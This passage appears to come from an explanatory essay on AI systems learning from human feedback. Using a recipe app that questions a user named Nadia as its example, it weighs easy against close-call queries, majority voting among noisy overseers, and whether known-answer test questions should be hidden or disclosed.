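### Where safeguards conflict

Asking only easy questions keeps an overseer accurate, but the learner doesn't learn about close calls. An app that asked Nadia only about gaps of 1 or more could rely on 95% of her answers but never learn how much cumin the family likes. To compare two similar soups, the app could ask eleven people who are each right 65% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 85% of the time, but the app would need to ask eleven questions for that one pair.

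This isn't worth it for a single dinner, because choosing the wrong soup loses only 0.2. It can be worth it when many decisions depend on the same close call, as with Laidlaw and Russell's official, whose quarantine threshold applies to every traveller. A developer could reserve some of the budget for such close calls and mix them with easier questions, so that the overseer doesn't face a long run of hard ones.

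Known-answer questions work best when the overseer can't recognise them, but hiding them can be misleading. In Habibian and colleagues' model, people infer from a question what the learner hasn't yet learned. If Nadia's app keeps testing her on whether the family eats meat, she may conclude that it hasn't learned the answer and waste time correcting a problem that doesn't exist. If the app marks the tests openly, she may take extra care over them or resent them as a sign of distrust. Telling her at the start that some questions are tests, without saying which, would avoid misleading her about what the app has learned, though she could still see the tests as a sign of distrust.
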